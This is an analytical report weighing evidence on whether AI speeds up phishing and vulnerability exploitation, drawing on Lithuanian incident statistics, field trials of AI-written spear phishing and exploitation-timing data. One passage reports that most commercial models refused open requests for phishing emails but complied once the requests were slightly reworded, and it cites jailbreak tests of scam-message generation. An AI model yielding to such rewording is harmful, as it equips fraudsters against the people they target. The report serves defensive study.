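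Part of the near-doubling in reported incidents may come from changes in the law. Lithuania extended its cybersecurity law to many more organisations, and by the end of 2025 the register of those with special duties listed 1,443. NKSC's oversight grew nearly fivefold during the year. When more organisations have a duty to report, there will be more reports even if attackers do nothing new. Serious incidents in Slovakia also rose, from 23 to 75, and its security authority attributed part of the increase to changes in legislation, according to TASR's *Cybersecurity Centre Records 1,650 Incidents in 2025, More Than in Prior Years* (2026). The Lithuanian ministry does not estimate how much of its country's increase is due to wider reporting, but it acknowledges that some incidents go unreported because organisations interpret the law differently or fail to recognise an incident.

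Officials in both countries whose counts fell have warned against reading the decline as a weaker threat. NÚKIB's director wrote in the agency's *Zpráva o stavu kybernetické bezpečnosti České republiky* ("Report on the state of cybersecurity in the Czech Republic") that, despite the 2025 decline, attacks were becoming more sophisticated, better targeted and in many cases more serious. Aleknavičius told Lrytas in October 2026 that fewer registered incidents did not mean the threats had disappeared. Agencies that depend on public money have an interest in saying this, but the Lithuanian property register case supports them.

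### The theft from the property register

BNS's *Lithuania probes theft of 600,000 records from state registry* (2026) reports that Lithuanian prosecutors announced on 22 May 2026 that intruders might have copied more than 600,000 records from state registers. The Centre of Registers, a state enterprise, keeps the official records of who owns property and companies. The intruders used the logins of institutions entitled to the data, according to AP's *Lithuania suspects foreign involvement in data leak* (2026), and the centre's head, Adrijus Jusas, resigned.

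The data protection inspectorate completed its investigation in October. It found that the attackers had got into the email accounts of two Migration Department employees and used them to access the registers, according to BNS's *Duomenų inspekcija dėl nutekintų RC duomenų atsakingoms institucijoms skirs baudas, papeikimą* (2026) ("Data inspectorate to issue fines and a reprimand over leaked register data"). The breach affected 678,976 property extracts concerning 538,226 people. That is about three quarters of the number affected by all the data breaches notified in 2025, which was about 713,000 by LRT's reading of the ministry's overview.

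Neither the email system nor the registers required multi-factor authentication, which is proof of identity besides the password. The centre did not restrict access to known internet addresses and did not adequately monitor users' queries. The inspectorate has begun proceedings to fine the centre and the government's IT and communications department, and it reprimanded the Migration Department. More than a thousand victims have joined a lawsuit seeking at least €6.69 million.

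The theft came to light through a citizen's letter rather than through monitoring. According to the interior minister in LRT's *Lithuania confirms intelligence officers among victims of major registry data breach* (2026), the citizen wrote to the authorities in late February to ask why the Migration Department was interested in their property. This led to an internal inquiry, and officials later found that someone might have stolen two employees' login details. Via Baltica's *Lithuania*, a news summary, dates the breach to March, which is hard to reconcile with a complaint in February unless the intruders were active over several weeks. The prime minister learned of the breach in early April and the public in late May. Without the letter, the largest known incident of the year might have been missing from the statistics for much longer.

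President Gitanas Nausėda said hostile states were probably responsible. A week after the announcement, the head of the State Security Department, which has officers among the victims, said nobody had confirmed this. The inspectorate's findings, as BNS reported them, do not mention AI. The attackers had little need of it once they controlled two inadequately protected accounts.

Zoja Antuchevič, a member of Lithuania's association of cybersecurity experts, argued in Diena.lt's *Kibernetinio saugumo ekspertė* ("Cybersecurity expert") that the greatest danger comes from increasingly targeted and complex attacks, not from the number of incidents. The register theft was certainly targeted, but the weaknesses that allowed it were basic. It does support her point about numbers, because the theft of half a million people's records may count as just one of the 64 break-ins at organisations that NKSC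 registered in the first nine months of 2026.

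## How does AI help attackers research targets and write phishing emails?

The CTAC analysts gave almost no evidence that AI speeds up research on targets or makes tailored emails cheaper. Other researchers have tested both claims, several times by sending phishing emails to real people and counting how many clicked.

A tailored phishing email takes more work than its length suggests. Suppose the target is an accountant at a furniture maker in Kaunas. The attacker first collects public information about her, such as a staff page with her job title and a post in which a supplier thanks her for a quick payment. He discards anything about other people with the same name and condenses the rest into a short profile. He uses the profile to choose a pretext, an invented reason for her to act, perhaps that the supplier has changed its bank. He then writes to her in Lithuanian, in the tone a supplier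 would use. If she asks which invoice he means, he needs a plausible answer quickly.

All of this used to require a person with patience, judgement and a good command of the language. A language model connected to a search engine can now do most of it. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a tool, built from commercial models of the time. It searched the web for each target, usually stopped after two to five sources, and wrote a profile and then an email. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the targets. Another 8% described the right person but contained little information, and 4% described the wrong person. Doing the same work by hand for four people took the researchers about 23 minutes of research and 10 minutes of writing per person. The tool did it for about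 four cents, though it was helped by details the participants had already given the researchers about where they studied or worked and in what field.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that was given only email addresses. Working with the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, which has 7,741 employees, the researchers found public information linked to the addresses of 4,010 of them. Small models that anyone can download used this information to write 4,010 emails in about 50 hours on a single graphics processor, or 45 seconds per person. The method is limited because the search found no usable information for the other 48% of the staff.

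The safeguards in commercial models did little to stop this kind of work. Most of the models that Heiding and colleagues tried refused an open request for a phishing email but complied when it was slightly reworded, and none ever refused to research a target. An honest user could make the same request, as with the hacking-contest questions that Gemini answered. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) later sent 240 requests for scam messages to six newer models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied least often. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with one or more of the approaches the researchers tried.

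Real attackers use AI models for research. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), the yearly report of the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea that used Gemini and ChatGPT as research assistants, including for reconnaissance. This evidence and the experiments make the NKSC director's remark about gathering information the best supported of his claims about phishing and reconnaissance.

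### Why small languages lose their protection

Lithuanian has only about three million speakers, and few foreign criminals write it well. It is also hard to fake because nouns and names change their endings depending on their role in the sentence. A greeting to a man called Antanas should begin "Antanai", so a template that pastes names from a list can get the first word wrong. For years, clumsy Lithuanian was a useful and easily noticed warning sign of phishing.

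A good language model usually gets such endings right and can match the tone of a bank or a tax office. This matters more in Lithuania than in Britain or the United States, where criminals could always find fluent writers of English. It also makes small countries more attractive targets, since a gang can add Lithuanian to a campaign without hiring anyone.

The reasoning is sound, but the experiments described here do not test it. They took place in the United States and Germany. Heiding and Lermen write that models easily overcome language barriers, but they tested only English requests. In Lithuania, registered social engineering incidents fell from 2,288 in 2024 to 1,551 in 2025, according to the country's National Cyber Security Centre. However, blocking malicious websites could hide an increase in attempts, and people do not report emails that they don't realise are deceptive.

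### What the trials found

In 2023, people still wrote better phishing emails than AI models did. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports a trial with 112 participants in which up to 44% clicked the link in emails written by GPT-4, compared with up to 79% for emails that people had designed using a method for making messages look credible and relevant.

A year later, the gap between AI and human experts seemed to have closed. Heiding and colleagues randomly divided 101 people, mostly from universities, into four groups. Of those who received an ordinary spam email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails the AI tool wrote and sent by itself, and 56% for the tool's emails when a person checked and sometimes corrected them first.

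These groups were small. The 54% for the automated emails represents 14 of 26 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 71%. The experts were also at a disadvantage because they wrote one email, about research jobs, for their whole group, while the tool wrote a different one for each person. The trial therefore shows that tailored AI emails did as well as a good general email by experts, which is a weaker result than matching experts who tailor theirs. A journal published the study in February 2026, but the click rates come from the same 101 people and 2024 models, so the journal version should not count as a second trial.

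Czybik and colleagues made the missing comparison by sending employees individually written, automated and generic phishing emails. A senior researcher with phishing experience wrote to 100 randomly chosen employees, spending five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing each email. Most other employees with public information about them received automated emails. The rest received either a generic password notice written by people or a generic survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

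| Type of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by people | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% in the first row because they divided by emails sent for that figure. Their control groups suggest that personalisation raises the click rate by less than the near tripling they report. Most recipients of the generic messages had no public information online, and such people seem to click less. To check for this, the researchers also sent the generic messages to 600 employees who did have public information. In those groups, about 7% clicked on the survey invitation and about 5% on the password notice. Among similar people, then, tailoring by AI raised the click rate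 by about half compared with the survey invitation and doubled it compared with the password notice. Only about 300 people received each message, so neither ratio is precise.

The human writer did more than twice as well as the models. One reason is that the researchers used small models, because they assumed an attacker would want to run them on his own machine and leave no records with a provider. When they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles. The researchers regard the human rate as an upper bound for better models. That is too cautious, because the rate comes from one researcher who had seven minutes per target, and a current frontier model could well exceed it.

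The automated emails were least effective on people with the most public information. These people clicked at a rate of 6.3%, hardly above the rate for the generic messages, compared with 12.7% for people with a small amount of public information and 12.1% for those with a medium amount. When the models had a detailed profile, they paraphrased more and went off topic, so the emails contained fewer concrete details. People with a large public presence may also be warier of messages from strangers.

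*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested how personal details affect the persuasiveness of phishing emails. The researchers asked 180 American workers for their job, their duties, a colleague's name and a shared project, then had GPT-4o write emails using varying amounts of this information. The workers rated 1,436 emails, knowing they were fake. Each additional level of detail raised the average score for convincingness by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds that someone said they would click by 28%. Details that matched a person's routine made a message more credible, while wrong or vague details aroused suspicion, as did requests that would normally come through another channel. This suggests that getting two or three details right helps an attacker more than collecting everything about a target.

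In another rating study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers had models write emails based on people's public social media posts. Participants tended to find the more personalised emails less suspicious, with a correlation of −0.49 between personalisation and suspicion. Like the workers Francia and colleagues surveyed, they judged example emails rather than handling their own mail.

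Fraudsters often target older people. Heiding and Lermen sent 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California one to three AI-written phishing emails each, 268 in total, and 12 people (11%) clicked. The trial included no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI made the messages more dangerous. The low click rate also does not mean that older people are harder to fool than students, because the emails were simple templates, such as an offer of free coffee, with little tailoring beyond a name.

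### What a click shows

In all the email trials that counted clicks, the link led to a harmless page. A real attacker usually needs the victim to do something more, such as type a password, and then has to get past any other protection on the account.

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a field study at a large university, compared phishing emails written by people and by a model on the same topics. It counted how many recipients clicked the link and how many then entered data on the page it opened. For a message about a timely event, 40 of 227 recipients clicked the link in the model's email, compared with 22 of 225 for the human-written one. The difference in data entry was much smaller, with 15 people entering data after the model's email and 12 after the human-written one.

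Records of real attacks are consistent with this. In the incidents that Boutemeur and colleagues collected for ENISA, 27% of phishing cases led to a known intrusion, compared with nearly 70% of cases in which attackers exploited a vulnerability. The outcome of the other phishing cases was unclear, so the true share for phishing may be higher.

The click rates in these trials may also be too high or too low. The staff in Braunschweig knew that a phishing exercise was coming and had instructions to delete anything suspicious, which probably lowered the rate. However, the university's spam filter let the researchers' emails through by arrangement, though this may have made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when they tested it. The participants in the trial by Heiding and colleagues had signed up for a study and expected "targeted marketing emails", so an unfamiliar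 message about research may have seemed less strange to them than to someone at work. But only 60 of the 101 showed any sign of reading their email that week, which may have lowered the rate.

For these reasons, the comparisons between groups are more useful than the percentages. Neither half nor a tenth is a reliable estimate of how many of a company's staff would fall for an AI-written email. The trials do show that automated emails beat generic ones and that, by 2024, they could compete with some human work. They did not test the last part of the process, adapting to replies, because the researchers did not answer anyone who wrote back.

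### The cost of a click

The Braunschweig trial makes it possible to put a figure on the saving that the CTAC analysts claimed for personalised attacks. An attacker pays for every message he sends, whether or not anyone clicks, so:

cost per click = cost per message ÷ click rate

Each automated email cost about $0.03 in searches and computing time. Each manual email took seven minutes, but Czybik and colleagues don't put a price on that time. Heiding and colleagues, in their own calculations, used average hourly wages of $34.55 for the United States and $5.47 for Russia, which would make seven minutes of work cost $4.03 in the United States and $0.64 in Russia.

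| Tailored emails | Cost per message | Clicks per email sent | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | $0.03 | 10% | $0.30 |
| By hand, US wage | $4.03 | 24% | about $16.80 |
| By hand, Russian wage | $0.64 | 24% | about $2.70 |

The human-written emails were much better, but each click cost nine to 56 times as much. They would also have taken far longer. At seven minutes each, 3,310 emails would take one person nearly ten weeks of full-time work.

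The $0.03 leaves out the cost of building the system. Heiding and colleagues estimate that their tool took 260 hours to develop, worth about $16,120 at an engineer's wage. Spread over a single campaign of 3,310 emails, that would add almost $5 to each, more than it costs to write one by hand at the American wage. Attackers save money if they run many campaigns, or if they buy or copy a tool somebody else built.

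Generic phishing also still takes very little work, because the same text can be sent to everyone. Tailored emails get more clicks from a fixed list of people. This is more valuable to an attacker trying to get into a particular ministry or company than to a fraudster with millions of addresses to choose from.

Heiding and colleagues also estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but this figure depends on assumptions that nobody has tested on criminals. They assume that a successful attack yields $136 and that each automated email takes one minute of human time. Because they lack data on how many clicks turn into money, they use the rate at which visitors to commercial websites become customers, which has a median of 2.35%. Under these assumptions, an attacker who could earn American wages would make $66 an hour more than in an ordinary job. If only the click rate changed,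 to 10% as in Braunschweig, he would make about $18 an hour less than in that job. An attacker who could earn Russian wages would still make about $11 an hour more. It is well established that AI makes phishing emails cheaper to write, but not that it makes phishing more profitable.

If most of the effort in fraud lies in turning a click into money, making emails easier to write removes only part of the work. This may help explain why criminals did not adopt AI spear phishing at once. In a discussion under the researchers' summary, *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, a reader asked why scammers were not already exploiting the method to the full. The researchers answered that this was "just a matter of time". The CTAC analysts' remark that AI-driven crime in 2025 was less active than predicted is consistent with such a delay.

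### Voices and faces

Phone calls used to be even harder to automate than emails because the caller has to respond at once. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which an AI system carried out vishing, or phishing by voice, by itself. The researchers recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website for study participants. The system got sensitive information from 52% of them, and from 77% of those who had not been warned about the risks of disclosing information. These rates probably overstate the danger, because study participants have less to lose than employees at work. The trial does show that models of 2024 could already keep up a deceptive conversation, which the email trials did not test.

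An AI caller need not imitate a specific person, but voice cloning can reproduce someone's voice from recordings. The *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) from KnowBe4, an American company that sells email security and staff training, describes the best-known case of a video deepfake. Criminals emailed an employee of the British engineering firm Arup an invitation to an online meeting, where pre-recorded deepfakes impersonated senior finance officials. They also sent the payment instructions by email, and the firm lost about £20 million. The deepfakes seemed to confirm a request that might have looked doubtful in writing, which made the usual advice to check who is asking ineffective.

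It is harder to say how common such attacks are. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reported that voice phishing and AI deepfakes became more common in 2025, but its summary does not separate calls made by people from calls made by machines. KnowBe4 (2025) announced that 77% of the phone numbers in phishing emails that asked the victim to call back led to AI-generated voices. The announcement gives no method, and some of these voices may only read out a menu, which is much simpler than persuading someone to transfer money. Human callers also remain effective, as the phone calls behind the Salesforce thefts show.

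### How can anyone tell that a model wrote an email?

The text of a phishing email rarely shows by itself whether AI wrote it. Sometimes a careless attacker leaves in traces such as a sentence that the model addressed to him instead of the victim. Investigators may also find the attacker's tools, and the model's supplier may find his request in its records, as Google did with Gemini. Such evidence is good for individual cases but covers only a small part of all phishing.

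To estimate what share of all phishing is written with AI, someone has to classify large numbers of emails by their style. Detectors do this fairly well in tests, but accuracy on a clean test set is weak evidence of accuracy on everyday phishing. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a detector that recognised phishing emails by GPT-4o with 96% accuracy. The developers of such a detector know which emails came from the model, but nobody knows this about the emails in a real inbox. The attacker may have used a different model, rewritten half of its text, or only asked it to correct his spelling. He may also have copied a genuine newsletter that a company wrote with AI.

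It is also unclear which emails should count as AI-assisted phishing. An email that a model wrote from a profile of the victim is a different threat from one that a criminal wrote himself and only translated with AI.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

In the summary of ENISA's 2025 report, Boutemeur and colleagues write that phishing campaigns using AI reportedly made up over 80% of the social engineering seen around the world by early 2025. This is the most widely repeated number on the subject, but it does not come from the 4,875 incidents that ENISA analysed. In the chapter on AI, they cite KnowBe4 for a narrower claim, that over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 reportedly used AI to some extent.

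KnowBe4's figure of 82.6% is a share of the phishing emails that its own email security product, Defend, detected from 15 September 2024 to 14 February 2025. Later versions of the claim presented it as a share of all phishing emails, and then of all social engineering in the world. Social engineering also includes phone calls, text messages and fake job interviews, which an email filter does not cover.

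KnowBe4 does not explain beside the figure how it recognised the use of AI or how much use was enough to count. It says only that the emails "utilized AI" or, in a similar statistic for the whole of 2024, "exhibited some use of AI". The rest of its discussion suggests a broad definition. Much of that discussion concerns polymorphic phishing, in which attackers send many copies of an email with small differences so that filters cannot match them. Its examples include subject lines that end in random characters, which a simple script could produce without AI. In another example, criminals used AI to generate harmless filler text that hid malicious code in an attachment. That would help an email get past a scanner but would not make it more convincing to a reader.

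News sites left out the remaining caveats. Cyber Daily's *AI-powered phishing attacks rose sharply in the last 6 months* (2025) presented the number as the share of phishing emails that "contain AI-generated elements". Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* later repeated ENISA's broader version of the claim. KnowBe4 then quoted ENISA's sentence in a blog post, *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe*. A reader who saw the number from both ENISA and KnowBe4 could easily believe they had reached it independently, although it came from a single source.

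KnowBe4 sells protection against the threat it measured, though that does not make its figure false. Most phishing emails in early 2025 had quite possibly passed through some AI tool, as had a great deal of ordinary business writing. But the figure is one vendor's unexplained estimate and should not be used as a measure of social engineering in general. It also does not show how many of the emails succeeded, because it counts them whether or not anyone believed them.

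It is hard to identify reliable trends in real attacks, even leaving aside whether AI wrote the emails. Francia and colleagues point out that some reports count complaints and others count confirmed breaches, so the available data cannot show whether phishing has become more targeted over time. The NKSC director's statement that attacks are becoming more precise is plausible given the trials, but there is no comparable evidence from real attacks.

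In 2025, CERT-EU responded to nine significant incidents at the EU institutions and agencies it protects, seven of which began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability. In its *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, CERT-EU predicted that AI-enabled social engineering would become much easier to scale, but it still named prompt patching of internet-facing systems as the most effective single defence.

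## Does AI shorten the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its exploitation?

The NKSC director said that AI lets attackers exploit security flaws sooner. Data from 2025, the year the CTAC report covers, do little to support his claim. Attackers took about as long to exploit flaws as in 2024, and the accounts of the fastest attacks don't mention AI. In 2026 attackers exploited more flaws, and more of them within a month of publication. AI may well have contributed, but the number of published flaws also rose sharply.

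### From discovery to patch

A vulnerability can go unnoticed in a program for years. A researcher who finds one normally tells the maker privately, which gives it time to write a fix. The maker then discloses the flaw by publishing a warning, usually together with the patch. The flaw's public identifier, a CVE number, typically appears at the same time, according to Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps*.

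After disclosure, attackers can read the same information as defenders. They write an exploit or wait for someone to publish a "proof of concept", a demonstration that the flaw can be used. They then scan the internet for machines running the program and attack the unpatched ones. With a zero-day, the maker may first learn of the flaw from the attacks.

AI can save time at several of these points. A model can search a program's code for mistakes. It can also compare a patched program with the old version, which shows what the maker changed and so roughly where the flaw was. A model can help adapt a known exploit to another version of the program, or sort scan results to pick out the machines most worth attacking.

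AI-generated exploit code is not always usable, and attackers who download faulty code may lose time. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit, recorded more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025, up 16.5% from the equivalent count a year earlier. Much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work or was misleading.

### What a few days are worth

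Suppose a company installs a patch 14 days after disclosure. The time during which attackers could use the flaw against it is:

exposed days = day of patching − day of first exploit

If a working exploit appears on day 5, the company is exposed for 9 days. If AI helps someone produce the exploit on day 1, the company is exposed for 13 days, or 44% longer.

Slower patching also leaves systems exposed for longer. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that in Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. If an exploit appears on day 5, the exposure grows from 27 days to 38. Those 11 extra days are nearly three times the 4 days attackers gain by having an exploit on day 1 instead. Attacks through known flaws can therefore become much more common even if attackers work no faster.

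### React2Shell and ToolShell

The CTAC report describes two attacks of the kind people often have in mind when they say that exploitation has become faster. In one, attackers were trying to exploit a flaw called React2Shell within hours of its disclosure. The flaw had the highest possible severity score on one of the two scales the analysts cite. The National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania calls the exploit "quite easy", since a simple web request could give an attacker access to the server. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, quickly added rules to block the attack, but attackers were still exploiting unpatched servers when the analysts wrote their report.

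ToolShell, an attack on Microsoft SharePoint servers, combined four flaws to give attackers full control of a server. Two of the flaws became public on 20 July 2025. Attacks came within hours of a published proof of concept, but these were not the first. At least two groups exploited SharePoint before Microsoft released its patches, and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), a summary of the yearly report by Mandiant, Google's incident response business.

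Neither account links the speed to AI, and there are simpler explanations. Exploiting React2Shell required so little skill that a model could not have saved an attacker much time. Once someone had published a working exploit for SharePoint, other attackers could copy it. The groups that attacked SharePoint before the patches are harder to explain this way, because they needed to find a flaw that was not yet public. One of the flaws let attackers get around an earlier patch. A model could help find such a flaw by checking the earlier patch for gaps, but skilled attackers can do this without AI.

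*Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the zero-days of 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), reports that Chinese espionage groups, which used to guard zero-days closely, increasingly share exploits. Several separate groups now often exploit the same flaw soon after its disclosure, which shortens the time to widespread attacks whether or not any of them uses AI.

### The 32.1% figure

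The CTAC analysts support their claim of faster exploitation with a VulnCheck figure, writing that attackers reportedly exploited 32.1% of vulnerabilities on or before public disclosure in 2025. Taken literally, this would mean that nearly a third of all flaws are under attack by the time they are disclosed.

The original figure, from *State of Exploitation* (Garrity, 2025), is a share of a much smaller group, the flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. VulnCheck found 432 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2025. For about 139 of them, that evidence dated from the day the CVE number was published or earlier. Most flaws are never included in such a count, and VulnCheck's total for the first half of 2026 equaled only 1.4% of the flaws published in that period.

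The 32.1% was up from 23.6% in 2024, partly because of how VulnCheck collected its data. In June 2025 the company issued CVE numbers for at least 32 flaws that were already under attack but had never received one, so each automatically counted as exploited before publication. Without 32 of them, the share would have been about 107 of 400, or 27%. Garrity also noted that evidence found later had raised the 2024 figure, which narrows the gap further.

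The share then fell. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that it was 28.96% of 884 flaws for the whole of 2025, which implies about 26% for the second half of the year if VulnCheck did not revise its earlier records much. VulnCheck had published the total of 884 months before NKSC publicised the CTAC report, so the analysts could probably have used the full-year figure.

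Even a correct version of the number would be weak evidence for or against the director's claim, because an attacker who exploits a flaw before its disclosure cannot have done so by reading the disclosure or the patch more quickly. AI could have helped the attacker find the flaw, but that is a different skill, and in 2025 Google had no confirmed example of it. In addition, Garrity points out that some cases in VulnCheck's count are not zero-days, because a software maker may publish a patch before the CVE number or on the same day.

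### How long attackers take

The flaws that matter most for the claim are those that attackers first exploit shortly after publication. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the number of exploited flaws by the time between publication of the CVE number and the first evidence of exploitation.

| First evidence of exploitation | All of 2025 | Share | First half of 2026 | Share |
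|---|---|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 256 | 29% | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 | 9% | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 | 26% | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 320 | 36% | 148 | 30% |

In the row for 1 to 31 days, the figure for the first half of 2026 almost equals the figure for all of 2025. This is what one would expect if attackers had become better at turning published information into exploits. The 2025 data show no such change, and Garrity described the timing of exploitation that year as "highly consistent" with 2024.

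Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, and treats this as a sign that attackers are moving faster. But about 200 flaws were exploited before publication or within 31 days after it, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. These appear to be half-year figures, since the table has 336 such flaws for all of 2025. Early exploitation therefore hardly grew in total, although more of it happened after publication and less before.

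The fall in the median is also weaker evidence of faster exploitation than it seems, because a median falls when fewer old flaws enter the count, even if attackers are no faster. Flaws more than two years old fell from 26% of VulnCheck's additions in 2025 to 19% in the first half of 2026. A surge in newly published flaws has a similar effect, because it gives attackers more recent flaws to choose from.

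Mandiant's measure suggests a much larger change. The average time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means exploitation began before the patch was available. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that this now happens "routinely".

An average can't show that, because a few long-running zero-days can pull it down. Imagine ten flaws, of which attackers exploit nine on day 5 after the patch and one 115 days before it:

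(9 × 5 − 115) ÷ 10 = −7

The average is the same as Mandiant's, but defenders had five days to act on nine of the ten flaws. Nobody outside Google can tell from the published average how close the real distribution is to this example. AI can also explain little of the 70-day fall in the average since 2018, because 64 of those days had gone by 2024, before the year in which CTAC says AI became a practical help to attackers.

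Verizon made the strongest claim about AI, but its own data do not support it well. Its press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) said attackers were using AI to shrink the time to exploit known flaws "from months to mere hours", and gave no measurement for this. The breaches in the study happened between November 2024 and October 2025, before the newest AI models were released. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers attributed the growth in exploitation more to organisations falling behind with patches than to AI. They found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those under attack, down from 38% a year earlier.

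Mandiant reached a similar judgement about AI. Kutscher writes that 2025 was not the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI" and that most still came from basic human and technical failures.

Data from Verizon and Mandiant help answer a question the CTAC analysts left open, whether attackers get in more often through phishing or through software flaws. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's study, more than by any other method. They did so in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, compared with 11% for voice phishing and 6% for email phishing. These are mostly cases serious enough for an organisation to call in investigators or report a breach, so they do not represent everyday fraud. In such cases, the speed of exploitation matters more than the quality of phishing emails.

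### Attacks on edge devices

The CTAC analysts see edge devices as the main target of exploitation in 2025. They cite RedNovember, a campaign against SonicWall, Cisco, Palo Alto, Fortinet and Ivanti equipment in government and technology networks. They also describe a flaw that Fortinet disclosed on 9 December 2025. The flaw let someone with an account in Fortinet's cloud service log in to other customers' devices if those customers had switched on single sign-on (one login for several systems).

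Other data confirm that attackers value these devices. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, including 21 in security and networking products for organisations. Just over half of the zero-day attacks that Google could attribute to state-backed espionage groups targeted edge devices and security equipment. Google counted 14 zero-days in edge devices but thinks the true number is higher, because most such devices cannot run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers.

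Many of the flaws were basic, such as a failure to check what users enter or whether they have permission to do something. Such mistakes seem well suited to automated searches, so AI could make edge devices easier to attack. However, there is no sign yet that attacks have shifted further towards them. Edge devices were the most targeted category in VulnCheck's data for 2025, but in the first half of 2026 a third of newly exploited flaws were in content management systems (the programs that run websites), mostly in WordPress add-ons. Between January and August 2026, edge and security devices accounted for 14% of the exploited flaws that Google recorded.

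Attackers can also stay on edge devices long after breaking in. Kutscher describes a malicious program, BRICKSTORM, that attackers install on these devices and that has stayed in place for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their records after 90 days, so by the time they find the program they can no longer tell how the intruder got in. For these victims, it makes little difference whether the attacker took one day or five to write the exploit.

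The BRICKSTORM attackers may also have found a way to exploit flaws sooner without relying on AI. Charrier and colleagues suspect that the attackers stole source code and development documents from technology companies to look for new flaws in those companies' products. The intruder at F5 gained the same advantage.

### Google's figures for 2026

The most recent large dataset is from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, and covers January 2025 to August 2026. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws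 disclosed in 2026.

Automatic numbering somewhat inflates the total number of disclosures. It produced about 5,000 entries for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *AI прискорює ескалацію кіберзагроз* (2026) ("AI is accelerating the escalation of cyber threats"). None of these entries led to a zero-day attack. Even if all of them date from 2026, they make up only about 8% of the flaws disclosed by August.

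Exploitation grew considerably, though more slowly than disclosure. The monthly average rose by two thirds, from 10.6 exploited flaws in 2025 to 17.6 in 2026. The increase was largest among flaws that Google considers high risk, which rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months of 2026. VulnCheck found only 10% more exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the preceding six months, but its list stops in June, is several times longer, and includes many flaws in minor website add-ons. Both sets of data could be right if the growth was concentrated in serious flaws and in the summer.

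Google attributes the growth mainly to flaws that already had a patch. By its monthly averages, attacks on these flaws did grow faster, from roughly three to between six and seven. But zero-days also rose, from 8 a month to 11, with a peak of 22 in August, and account for over 40% of the increase.

Google's researchers suggest that AI may play a role in this. They write that "it is possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI to analyse patches, announcements and published exploit code than to look for new zero-days. This fits the data, but it is a hypothesis. News coverage made it sound more certain. Greig (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Record, quoted the cautious sentence but also wrote that the researchers had found hackers getting better at using AI to scan patches. The Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение left out the qualification.

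More exploited flaws also don't necessarily mean faster exploitation. The figures Markovic and Greig report include no average time from disclosure to attack. Google's main example of speed is a flaw in BeyondTrust, a program for remote access to computers. One group exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven days. React2Shell came under attack even faster, within hours, in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the CTAC analysts describe attempts on React2Shell, while Google describes actual exploitation.

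### Flaws that AI finds

The BeyondTrust case was new in that an AI research agent called Hacktron found the flaw autonomously. The attacks began after the flaw's disclosure, and nothing in Google's account indicates that the attackers used AI. AI can therefore lead to more attacks even when only defenders use it, because attackers can learn from each disclosure where to look in unpatched machines.

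By spring 2026, AI models had become very good at finding software flaws. In April, deSouza (2026) wrote in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that general-purpose models could excel at this without special training. He expects AI to make software harder to attack in the long run, but sees a dangerous period before developers have fixed existing programs.

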